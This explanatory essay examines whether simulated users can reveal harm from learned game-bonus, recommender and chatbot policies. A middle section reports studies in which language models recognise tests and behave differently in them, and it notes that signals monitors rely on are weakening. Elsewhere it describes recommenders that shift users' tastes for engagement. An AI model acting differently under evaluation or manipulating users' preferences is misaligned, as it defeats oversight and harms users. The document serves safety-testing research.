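Simulating more players doesn't help if the user model can't produce a vulnerable one. The $p$ in the formula is the share of vulnerable players among simulated players, not real ones. If it is zero, the test will find none, however many players it simulates. For example, a studio might vary its simulated players' patience and skill within ranges fitted to its logs. A large enough sample will include some extremely patient players, but none who spend more to win back their losses, because no combination of patience and skill produces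 that behaviour.

A large sample can make this mistake more convincing. If 1,000 simulated players show no harm, the usual statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such players would be harmed. In a game with ten million players, that could still be up to 30,000 people. Even this limit applies only to players like the simulated ones, who do not include the loss-chasers.

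Simulated users with a weakness must also show the signs that the policy uses to detect it. Suppose the tester adds players who chase losses but gives them ordinary histories, with no late-night sessions or bursts of spending. A policy that learned to detect those signs in real players will treat the simulated ones like anyone else, and they will come through the test unharmed. The tester may not know which signs matter, because the policy learned them from data, but can avoid guessing by copying whole histories from real players.

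### Where the money comes from

Free-to-play games typically earn most of their purchase revenue from a small minority of players. Suppose 2% of players spend 100 a month and the rest spend 1. The 2% then provide 67% of the revenue, and a policy that gets them to spend 50% more raises the total by 34%. The studio could easily see a gain that large in its average spending per player, but would probably read it as a success. A small simulated test could miss the effect altogether, because a sample of 100 players has a 13% chance of including no heavy spenders. Average spending in that sample would be 1 instead of about 3.

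Some heavy spenders can afford an expensive hobby and are glad to have it, so heavy spending alone doesn't show exploitation. The main reason for concern is loot boxes, which sell a random chance at an item. Lee and colleagues found them in 37 of the 40 Korean games they examined, and cite earlier work linking random rewards to compulsive spending. Surveys have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on questionnaires for problem gambling. The surveys don't show whether loot boxes encourage gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Even the second possibility is worrying for a studio testing its bonus policy, because its highest spenders would then include an unusual number of people who find it hard to stop.

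Games already vary their offers by spending history without using learned policies. Lee and colleagues found special benefits for a first purchase in 17 of the 40 games. One of these, *Wuthering Waves*, doubles what a player gets for the first payment but adds only 13% to later ones. A learned policy could make much finer distinctions between players. If it is trained to maximise revenue, it would gain most by distinguishing among the heaviest spenders. A simulated population fitted to typical players would be least accurate for those people.

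### When the policy can tell a test from real use

A policy may also treat simulated users differently from real people, even if it can't detect that it is being tested. The therapy chatbot, for example, would have behaved well with any simulated user who seemed independent. A policy that is itself a large language model, as in a shopping assistant or a companion app, may also detect that the conversation is a test.

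Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 study, later worked at OpenAI on measuring whether models recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own earlier work came from tests or ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, but doesn't establish that it behaved differently during them.

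Newer models seem to act on such suspicions fairly often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, treating the situation as a test was judged to have shaped a substantive choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour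 are weakening.

Models that suspected they were being tested behaved better in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing the suspicion of a test led to more lying, rule-breaking and other covert acts, and adding it led to fewer.

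A later OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models responded to safety-relevant warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar moments of real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gaps at 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' output included a suspicion of being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

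The explanation seems to be what the models guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. These figures show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, while telling it the right purpose raised the rate substantially and telling it a wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

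If a shopping assistant recognises that it is being tested, the result could mislead in either direction. An assistant that treats the test as a check on customer welfare may apply less pressure than usual, which gives false reassurance. One that treats it as a sales contest may press harder than it does with real customers, which causes a false alarm. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a bad result also needs checking. Comparisons between policies may be more reliable, since OpenAI reports that models with higher scores on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use.

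These studies tested language models on coding, chat and office work. They did not measure whether a policy can tell a simulated customer from a person, though language models playing customers write long, polite messages that could make them recognisable. Even partial recognition would make rare harm harder to find. Suppose 2% of simulated customers are vulnerable, and the policy recognises four out of five simulated customers and treats them well. Harm then appears in only 0.4% of conversations, and the tester needs 748 simulated customers instead of 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the policy recognises 98.9% of them, the tester needs about 13,600, and if it recognises all of them, the test cannot reveal the harm at any sample size.

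One way round the problem is to start from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real use. For the bonus game, a studio could take real players' histories up to a given moment and record what the new policy would offer next. Vulnerable players would appear in their true proportion, with whatever signs of vulnerability the policy has learned to use. The studio could see whom the policy would single out, but not how those players would respond, because they never received the new offer.

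Replay also has gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. They also left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which some people may well choose for the kind of personal problem that a harmful policy would exploit. When a model uses outside tools, such as a shop's order system, another program has to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial, and that more capable models are better at spotting them. A studio that upgrades its assistant therefore has to check again whether the new model can distinguish the test from real use.

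## Harm that builds up over weeks or months

A simulator can run a month of the bonus game in minutes. But if the simulated player starts every day in the same condition, the month is just the first day repeated thirty times. To detect slow harm, a test needs a simulated player whose condition each day depends partly on the days before.

In real people, the effects of one session carry over to later ones. Playing every evening can become a habit. Players may also develop tolerance, so that a bonus that was exciting in the first week does little by the sixth, and the policy may respond with larger bonuses. Tastes change too. A player who was up until two may be too tired the next night to resist another round, and money spent in the first week is still gone in the fourth. Some players come to regret their playing, try to stop, and return a few days later. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point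 out that a recommender can't make anyone addicted in one step, but a system trained over a long period could do so gradually.

### A stock of past use

The 2020 experiment on social media described earlier, in which people set limits on their own apps, also produced a simple model of habit. Allcott and colleagues treat habit as a stock that past use fills up and time drains:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t).$$

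Here $x_t$ is a person's daily use in period $t$, $s_t$ is the stock of habit, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the share that survives to the next period. In the simplest version of the model, use is

$$x_t = b + \lambda s_t + g,$$

where $b$ is the use the person would choose with no habit, $\lambda$ is the strength of the habit, and $g$ is the extra use caused by temptation. People don't want this extra use when they think about it in advance.

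To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and by 12 in the next three. These figures imply that $\rho$ is about 0.30 and $\lambda$ about 1.15. The time limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, which gave an estimate of $g$.

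With these numbers, the effect of removing temptation should grow as the habit drains away:

| Time without temptation | Predicted fall in daily use |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | 24 minutes |
| Weeks 4–6 | 33 minutes |
| Weeks 7–9 | 38 minutes |
| Weeks 10–12 | 41 minutes |
| Long run | 48 minutes |

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from the long-run figure. If a bonus policy increased temptation, and habit worked the same way in games, a three-week test would show only half of the eventual effect.

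However, the effect of the real limits shrank slightly over twelve weeks when it should have grown. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that habit may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people gradually lost the motivation to use the limits. The measured effect, about 16% of use, is therefore better supported than the 31%, although most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger long-run figure.

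The experiment also provides evidence on how far ahead a simulated player should plan. People who knew three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut down correctly predicted that the reduction would outlast the payments. Someone acting on that knowledge would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier, but people's early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for someone who plans ahead fully. A simulated player who plans perfectly would avoid forming habits it will regret, so a test that used one could make a harmful policy look safe.

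Whether a habit harms people is harder to measure. In the full model, the stock also affects wellbeing directly, through a term $\phi s_t$. $\phi$ is negative if months of heavy use leave people worse off, for example because they are tired, and positive if those months leave them better off, perhaps with more friends. But in the simplest version, people ignore the future when they choose, so $\phi$ doesn't affect what they do and can't be inferred from logs of their use. Allcott and colleagues couldn't estimate it, so they couldn't calculate the full effect on welfare.

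Surveys can fill part of this gap. The people who were paid and those who could set limits both said they lost less sleep to their phones and less often used them for longer than they intended. Overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations among those who were paid, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and anxiety did not clearly change. But these surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

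Individuals differ widely from the averages. In a 2026 summary of the work, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and short videos have spread widely since 2020, so the estimates may not apply to a game played by teenagers.

### An addicted snake

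The computer scientists Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) also tried to model addiction with reinforcement learning, in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They started from a theory of drug addiction by the neuroscientist David Redish. An ordinary learner adjusts its expectations until rewards no longer surprise it. Redish proposed that drugs such as cocaine produce a surge of dopamine that acts like a pleasant surprise every time, even when the person fully expects it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. With an ordinary reward of 1, the learner's expectation levels off at 1. With a surprise of 1 that never fades, it rises by 0.1 with each dose and reaches 10 after a hundred doses.

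A designer could give a simulated player this trait, but coins don't act chemically on dopamine the way cocaine does, so the designer would be assuming much of what the test is meant to find out.

Behzadan and colleagues use a simpler mechanism. They trained a program to play Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that is worth $k$ times as much reward as a seed but makes the snake $u$ cells longer, which leaves less room to move. They call the snake addicted if it prefers the drug even though the drug leaves it in a worse position for the rest of the game. On an $n \times n$ grid with a snake of starting length $L_0$ and a discount of $\gamma$ on later rewards, they derive two conditions for addiction:

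$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k}{u} < 1.$$

The first condition means that the extra reward from one drug fruit is greater than the total discounted reward the snake could still earn by filling the grid with seeds. The second means that the drug gives less reward than seeds do for each grid cell used up.

The experiments don't test these conditions properly. The grid was 8 by 8 and the snake began with a length of 4, so the right-hand side of the first condition is 60. Behzadan and colleagues say a run with $k = 6$, $u = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ meets both conditions, but the left-hand side is only 5.6. To meet the first, $k$ would have to be above 55. The second would then require $u$ to be even higher, so a snake that ate a single fruit would nearly fill the grid. Snakes trained with the drug did score lower than snakes for which the fruit had no effect, and they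 ate slightly more drugs than seeds. But they ate about as many drugs when $k$ was 1.5 as when it was 6, and the researchers acknowledge that the snakes may have settled on a poor strategy because they didn't explore enough.

The definition also leaves out a conflict common in addiction, where people often do what they would rather not do. When the first condition holds, eating the drug earns the snake more total discounted reward, even after subtracting what it gives up later, so eating it is the right choice by the snake's only standard. A simulated player can't represent the conflict unless its designer gives it a second standard, as Allcott and colleagues do by separating temptation from the use people would choose in advance.

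### When the policy changes what people want

Separating temptation from considered choice doesn't settle every case, because a policy may also change what a person would choose on reflection. Someone who downloaded the game for its puzzles may, after two months of bonuses, care mainly about the bonuses and be content with that.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict such changes before a new policy goes live. They train a neural network on logs of what an existing recommender offered people and what they picked. At each step, the network estimates the person's current tastes. A fixed rule turns those tastes into probabilities of picking each item, and training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the real picks. To test a new policy, they let it choose what to offer,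 use the probabilities to simulate a pick, add both to the person's history and estimate the tastes again. Repeating these steps predicts how the policy would change the person's tastes over time.

They then compare the predicted tastes with two references. One is the person's tastes at the start. The other is the tastes the person would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for natural change. The distance from a reference is

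$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{ref}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the person picks under the new policy, $u_t$ is their tastes at that moment, and $u_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference tastes. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those tastes. Suppose a player now gets a value of 4 from each bonus round but would have got 0 with their original tastes. Each round then adds 4 to the distance.

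The main tests used simulated users throughout, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. The researchers wrote rules for how these users' tastes change, and deliberately made some tastes more profitable for a recommender than others. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. They also trained several recommenders, including one that considered only the next pick and one that planned ahead. The table shows the total value of the items people picked, judged in three ways:

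| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next pick only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead gained the most engagement by moving people towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. Its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes people started with. The penalty prevented most of this but also reduced engagement somewhat.

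The figures in the table come from the true rules, which a studio would not have. When the researchers used the fitted network to evaluate the same two recommenders that plan ahead, it ranked them correctly but made the harmful one look much better than it was. Measured by tastes under random recommendations, the network's estimate of the harmful recommender's value was 2.05, while the true value was −1.09. The network also estimated the difference between the two recommenders at 1.8, when it was really 5.7. The user model therefore gave partly false reassurance, even though its designers had built the world it was modeling and trained it on data from a mixture of policies.

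Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the work a first step and say they can't guarantee that it would carry over to real users. Ten picks may take only a few minutes, so the tests don't show whether the method can predict a change over months. Neither steering nor a large distance proves harm, since someone may be grateful that a recommender introduced them to jazz.

A policy that adapts to a player can also hide a change in the player's preferences. Vinogradov and Harrison (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models*, give the example of a game that detects a player's preference for combat and removes other options. If the player later comes to prefer diplomacy, they have few chances to choose it, so they keep fighting, which strengthens the game's estimate that they prefer combat. In the bonus game, a player who has lost interest in bonuses may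 likewise keep collecting them because the policy offers little else.

One proposed remedy is to add small optional objects of other kinds, such as a trapped frog to rescue or some cloth to collect, and see which ones the player picks. An algorithm learns from these choices which kinds to offer. In a text game, when the preferences of three kinds of artificial player suddenly changed, the algorithm quickly learned the new ones.

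They then tried the method on people, keeping data from 29 participants. The game's estimate similarly moved towards the new preference once the optional objects appeared. But the researchers had told people to prefer diplomacy for 20 turns and then switch to crafting. The study therefore shows that the method can detect a change in what people do, but it provides no evidence about when or why real players' tastes change. A simulated player would have to get both right over a month. The people also played in a larger world than the artificial players, with small prizes for picking the objects. The researchers think the prizes may have made the objects too tempting.

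### Do language models gamble like people?

A tester might hope that a language model already has the habits and temptations that would otherwise have to be written into a simulated player. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 10% of each bet. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when every bet was fixed at $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet anything from $5 to $100.

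Larger bets don't fully explain the difference. In one experiment with a maximum bet of $70, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the bet it chose at the start, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. In an investment game, asking the models to set their own profit goal roughly doubled bankruptcies, and the models often raised the goal as they played.

Some of this apparent loss chasing is arithmetic. The researchers measured the bet as a share of the money left, and after a loss this share rose by 58% when models could choose their bets. A player who bets $20 out of $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised the share by a quarter, from 20% to 25%, without changing the bet. Lee, Shin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the share as a measure of exposure to risk. Bankruptcy is also an ambiguous sign, because anyone who never stops playing this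 machine will eventually go broke, whatever their reason for continuing.

The researchers use "addiction-like" only to describe the pattern of behaviour, not to claim that the models feel craving or withdrawal. A person may chase a loss because the money was for rent, or because stopping would mean admitting that it is gone. A language model doesn't need the money, and it starts the next game with another $100. It may bet badly because it misjudges the odds, because it learned from stories about gamblers, or because it takes the prompt as an invitation to keep playing. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that came with free betting, but many people with a gambling problem already know that the odds are against them.

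The researchers have some evidence about causes. Showing the models an example game in which a player raised the stakes seldom led to more bankruptcies, so the models weren't simply copying the prompt. In two models, adding a pattern of internal activity taken from bold bets made the next bets larger. This shows that the pattern influences betting, but not how the models acquired it or whether anything similar happens in people.

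As with tricks in page design, a safeguard can look better in a test than it is if simulated users and people behave the same way for different reasons. If a studio displayed the odds in its game, a simulated user that had misjudged them might stop playing, but a person trying to win back rent money might continue.

The games were also short, lasting about 16 to 20 rounds in the conditions where the researchers report a length, and no model carried debt or lost sleep from one game into the next. The study therefore can't show harm building up, but it does show that language models aren't always too careful. The same kind of program that claims to shred every document may bet recklessly in a different setting, so a tester would need to check for each weakness separately.

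### Eight weeks against one conversation

The habit model suggests that short tests underestimate harm, but an experiment on political persuasion shows that they can also greatly overestimate it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of three chatbots. The first argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second and third were ordinary chatbots, but people assigned to the third then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

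Suppose a tester had only the result of the open conversation and wanted to predict the effect of eight weeks. One such conversation a week would give 8 × 21 = 168 points, which is impossible on a scale of 100. The tester might then allow for people forgetting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40% remains after a month and the effect fades at a steady rate, about 81% survives each week, and eight weekly conversations add up to

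$$21 \times (1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^7) \approx 90 \text{ points}.$$

That is still about ninety times the measured effect of the covert chatbot. For this calculation to give 1 point, each week of covert persuasion would have to have an effect of about 0.2 points, or 1% of the effect of an open conversation.

One likely reason is that an argument can only persuade people who encounter it, and experiments usually guarantee that participants do. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for example, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. A covert chatbot has to wait until a user mentions a topic such as the minimum wage during an unrelated task, such as working on a spreadsheet, and the user can ignore its remark. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion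 poses to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

A simulated test can easily have the same fault. If the simulated user discusses the target subject in every conversation and reads every reply, it gets more exposure than real users usually do. Multiplying the result by the number of weeks would then magnify the overestimate into a serious false alarm.

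*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Studies have found AI more persuasive than expert humans, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. This only weakly supports the experiment's conclusion, since covert persuasion is meant to go unnoticed. The experiment is better evidence because it had a control group.

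But it does not isolate the effect of time, because the covert and open chatbots differed in method as well as in how long people used them. The difference between 1 point and 21 points therefore can't be attributed to time alone. A small effect on political opinion also doesn't mean that a bonus policy would have a small effect on play. A bonus policy acts after every round, whether or not a particular subject comes up, and each extra round can strengthen the habit of playing. Eight weeks of bonuses could therefore have a far larger effect than eight weeks of occasional arguments, or very little effect if players get bored and leave.

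## How to check a simulator for this purpose, and what to combine it with

To find out whether its simulated players form habits, get bored and leave as real ones do, a studio has to compare them with real people. The table lists five such checks, from weakest to strongest, and what passing each one would let the studio claim about the bonus game.

| Check | A pass supports the claim that | It leaves open |
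|---|---|---|
| Experts find the simulated play believable | The program has no glaring faults | Whether the players respond to bonuses as people do |
| Averages match the logs | The simulator reproduces overall play under the old policy | Whether the right players make the right choices |
| Decisions match within outcome groups, such as players who later quit | Simulated quitters don't behave like people who stay | How either group would respond to a new policy |
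| The simulator predicts responses to a policy absent from its data | It can cope with a change of roughly that kind and size | Larger or different changes |
| The simulator reproduces the result of a live experiment | Its estimates of that measure are useful for similar policies | Anything the experiment didn't measure, such as regret |

A simulator can pass a later check and fail an earlier one. For instance, it might predict clicks well but write messages that no person would write.

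### Believable players and matching averages

Judging by eye is quick and will catch a simulated player who spends coins they don't have, but it is much less reliable for feelings. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), people shopped for clothes with a chatbot and then reported how they had felt at each turn. Other people read the conversations and guessed those feelings. Their guesses correlated with the shoppers' own reports at only 0.155 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A language model did about equally badly, yet it agreed fairly well with the outside readers, at 0.579 for satisfaction and 0.485 for frustration. So an expert and a language model could both tell a studio that a simulated player seems content, and both be wrong.

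Simulated behaviour can also look real but respond wrongly to a new policy. *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated shoppers against 64,729 sessions from a large Asian shopping platform. Annotators saw a real session beside a simulated one and had to say which was which. For a simulator called Customer-R1, they answered "unsure" 47% of the time. Yet Customer-R1 reproduced only 19% of the real effect of a change in the platform's ranking policy.

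Customer-R1 had also done well on averages. In single sessions, its click rate on the main feed was off by 0.023 clicks per action, the second-smallest error of the nine simulators tested. A simulator called STA had an error almost five times as large but reproduced 30% of the policy's effect, more than Customer-R1 did.

For example, suppose real players start another round 70% of the time after a bonus and 50% of the time without one. If the old policy gives a bonus after half the rounds, they continue 60% of the time overall. A simulated player that ignores bonuses and continues 60% of the time matches that average. But if a new policy gives bonuses after 90% of rounds, real players continue 68% of the time, while the simulated player still continues 60% of the time.

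Comparing complaints is a weaker version of this check. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, 2026) compared the problems simulated users reported with those in public app reviews and support messages. For one app, the overlap was 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, and such estimates were unstable when Maiorano resampled the data. Maiorano offers the method as a way to spot gross mismatches early and doesn't claim that the simulated users behave like individual people.

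### Players who quit and players who stay

To check the simulator's decisions within outcome groups, the studio groups logged players by what they did later, such as deleting the game, asking for a refund or setting a limit on their play. It then cuts off each player's history at several points and has the simulator make the next decision. The outcome-conditioned contrast used for the matchmaking service is an example of this check.

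Suppose future quitters really start another round 60% of the time, and future stayers 80%. If stayers are three times as common as quitters, a simulator that gives both groups 75% would match the overall average but fail to reproduce the reluctance of people who are about to leave.

As with the matchmaking service, some of the error in each group is unavoidable. The studio can estimate how much by training a separate model to predict the next decision from the same histories. The studio should use the outcome groups only for checking, because giving them to the simulator would cause look-ahead bias.

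### A deliberately bad recommender

The fourth check needs people's responses to at least two policies, one of which the simulator's builder sets aside. Meshi and colleagues designed their study to collect such responses. They gathered 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants and randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a bad recommender. They instructed it to misread requests slightly, dwell on unimportant details and add irrelevant fun facts, and they also made its product search worse. Participants reported frustration more than twice as often with it as with the good recommender.

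The researchers built three simulated shoppers from language models. One received only a prompt, another also saw three similar real conversations at each turn, and a third had extra training on real conversations. For the main test, the real conversations all came from the good recommender, and the simulated shoppers then talked with the bad one.

Both simulators that used real conversations showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with examples was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of 11 measures of behaviour, and the one with extra training was closer on nine. This is encouraging because neither had any data about the bad recommender.

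The simulators did much worse at matching when real shoppers end the conversation, which matters more for exploitation. The researchers measured the largest gap, at any conversation length, between the share of simulated shoppers who had finished and the share of real ones who had. The gap was 87 percentage points for the prompted simulator, although its prompt said it could leave if annoyed, and 44 points for the simulator with extra training. Two random groups of real shoppers using the good recommender differed by only 3 points.

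The version with extra training came within 1.5 points of people in accepting recommendations. Strangely, it was closer to people on eight of the 11 measures than was a version trained on the full set of conversations, including those with the bad recommender. Differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the results, so a studio should repeat such a test several times before relying on it.

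None of the simulators produced conversations that passed as real. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.4% of being real, and even a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A policy could use these differences to recognise test users and treat them differently.

Meshi and colleagues note that they tested only one kind of bad behaviour. Their recommender was also unhelpful, which gives people a reason to leave, whereas an exploitative policy gives them reasons to stay. A simulated shopper could react sensibly to a bad shop assistant and still have none of the weaknesses a bonus policy would exploit. Tennenholtz and colleagues later used the same protocol to collect conversations with more assistants, but those assistants also differed mostly in style. A more relevant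 test would hold back data from a schedule known to steer people.

### Comparing simulations with live results

For the fifth check, Zhao and colleagues used an A/B test that the shopping platform had already run on two ranking policies. They gave each policy 5,000 simulated users and measured the difference in clicks per item shown. The simulated difference ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real one. If the new policy had really added 10 clicks per 1,000 items shown, the simulators would have predicted between 0.04 and 21.5 extra clicks.

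The best simulator, which the researchers built themselves, reproduced 71.3% of the real effect. The other four trained on shopping behaviour reproduced between 2.0% and 29.7%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, estimated the effect at 1.576 and 2.154 times its real size. A studio that chose a simulator without this check could therefore miss almost all of a policy's effect or estimate it at about twice its real size.

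But this comparison covers only one pair of policies and measures only clicks. It can't show whether the best simulator, which reproduced 71% of the real effect here, would reproduce 71% of the next one or 20%, so a tester can't correct its estimates by dividing by 0.71. The live result also existed before the simulations ran, so nobody had to commit to a prediction.

In their study of YouTube Music, Hsu and colleagues used simulation alongside live tests of the list of artists offered to new users. A poor live test of this list is damaging because people sign up only once. The researchers connected their simulated users to the production system, so the simulation included everything else that affects what a user sees.

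The simulation's forecast of a small rise in the number of artists selected came close to the figure after launch. A live experiment with about 134,000 users had pointed the other way, to a fall of 0.76%, though with a margin of error of about four points on either side. (The launch figure compares users before and after the change, so it assumes that nothing else altered their behaviour.)

The team then used simulation to choose among three newer versions of the policy. The simulation predicted that the best version would raise the click rate by 1.15%. In the live test, that version raised it by 2.06%, and the company launched it.

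The researchers also tested whether simulation could rank three settings of another policy. For the number of artists selected, the simulation ranked them in the same order as a large live experiment. Only one of three smaller live experiments matched that order. The simulation's match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the top two settings differed by 0.04 percentage points in the large experiment, with margins of error above one point, and a random guess would get the order right one time in six. The simulation failed on the number of artists shown, predicting a 0.75% rise for the setting that produced a 0.29% fall in the large experiment.

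Hsu and colleagues worry more about underestimating a policy than overestimating it. A company tests an overestimated policy live and discovers the mistake, but it may discard a good policy that was underestimated. In a test for exploitation, underestimating the harm is also the worse mistake, because the harmful policy then reaches real players.

### Correcting the simulation with a human sample

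A studio could also accept that its simulator is wrong, measure by how much, and correct for it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers do this with language models that stand in for participants in experiments. It warns that the correction can still be needed when the model is highly accurate. In one demonstration, a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Errors cause this problem when they vary with the thing being studied, such as which policy a player faces, even if they average zero.

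The correction needs $n$ real people whose outcomes the researcher has measured, the simulator's predictions for those same people, and its predictions for a much larger group of $N$ others. The estimate of the average outcome is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\left(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\right),$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the real people's average outcome, $\bar f_n$ is the average prediction for them, $\bar f_N$ is the average prediction for the larger group, and $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

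Suppose 200 real players under the learned policy play an average of 14 minutes longer than they planned. The simulator predicts 9 minutes for those 200 and 10 minutes for 20,000 other players. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 14 − (9 − 10) = 15 minutes. The simulator's prediction is 5 minutes too low for the real players, but that error cancels out. The simulator only adjusts the estimate because the 200 are probably a little better at stopping than most players. If its predictions are useless, the best $\lambda$ is 0, which leaves the human average unchanged.

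The method can work with an inaccurate simulator, but it assumes that the real people come from the same population as the larger group, or that the researcher can reweight them to match. It also assumes that the simulator wasn't trained on the real people's data. The human sample has to be large enough to measure the simulator's error reliably. Another version learns how the error depends on people's traits and subtracts the error it predicts for each person. This works only if it learns that pattern correctly, and with few people it may learn noise instead.

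So far the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave as much information as 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large simulated group, a sample of $n$ people has an effective size of $n/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and real outcomes. A correlation of 0.35 gives a gain of 14%, and doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of 0.71.

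For the bonus game, correction could therefore make a trial slightly smaller but not replace it. To correct a prediction about the learned policy, the studio needs outcomes from people who have played under that policy. Hullman and colleagues mention a proposal to simulate experiments that would be too risky to run on people, such as new versions of the Stanford prison experiment, but then there would be no human sample to correct with.

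### A protocol for the bonus game

A studio could combine these methods in five steps. Each has some precedent, but nobody appears to have used all five on one product.

| Step | What researchers or companies have done | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a known schedule | Tested schedules built for one user model on another | Using a planted schedule to pass or fail a game's simulator |
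| Vary the user model | Compared how policies built on different user models affect people | Acting on the worst credible result |
| Add vulnerable types | Trained chatbots on simulated users, 2% of them vulnerable | Testing a finished game policy this way |
| Run a small consented trial | Tried policies trained in simulation on paid volunteers | A trial that measures harm and has stopping rules |
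| Watch logs and complaints | Run A/B tests routinely; developed a log audit on laboratory tasks | A lasting comparison group and a rule for withdrawing the policy |

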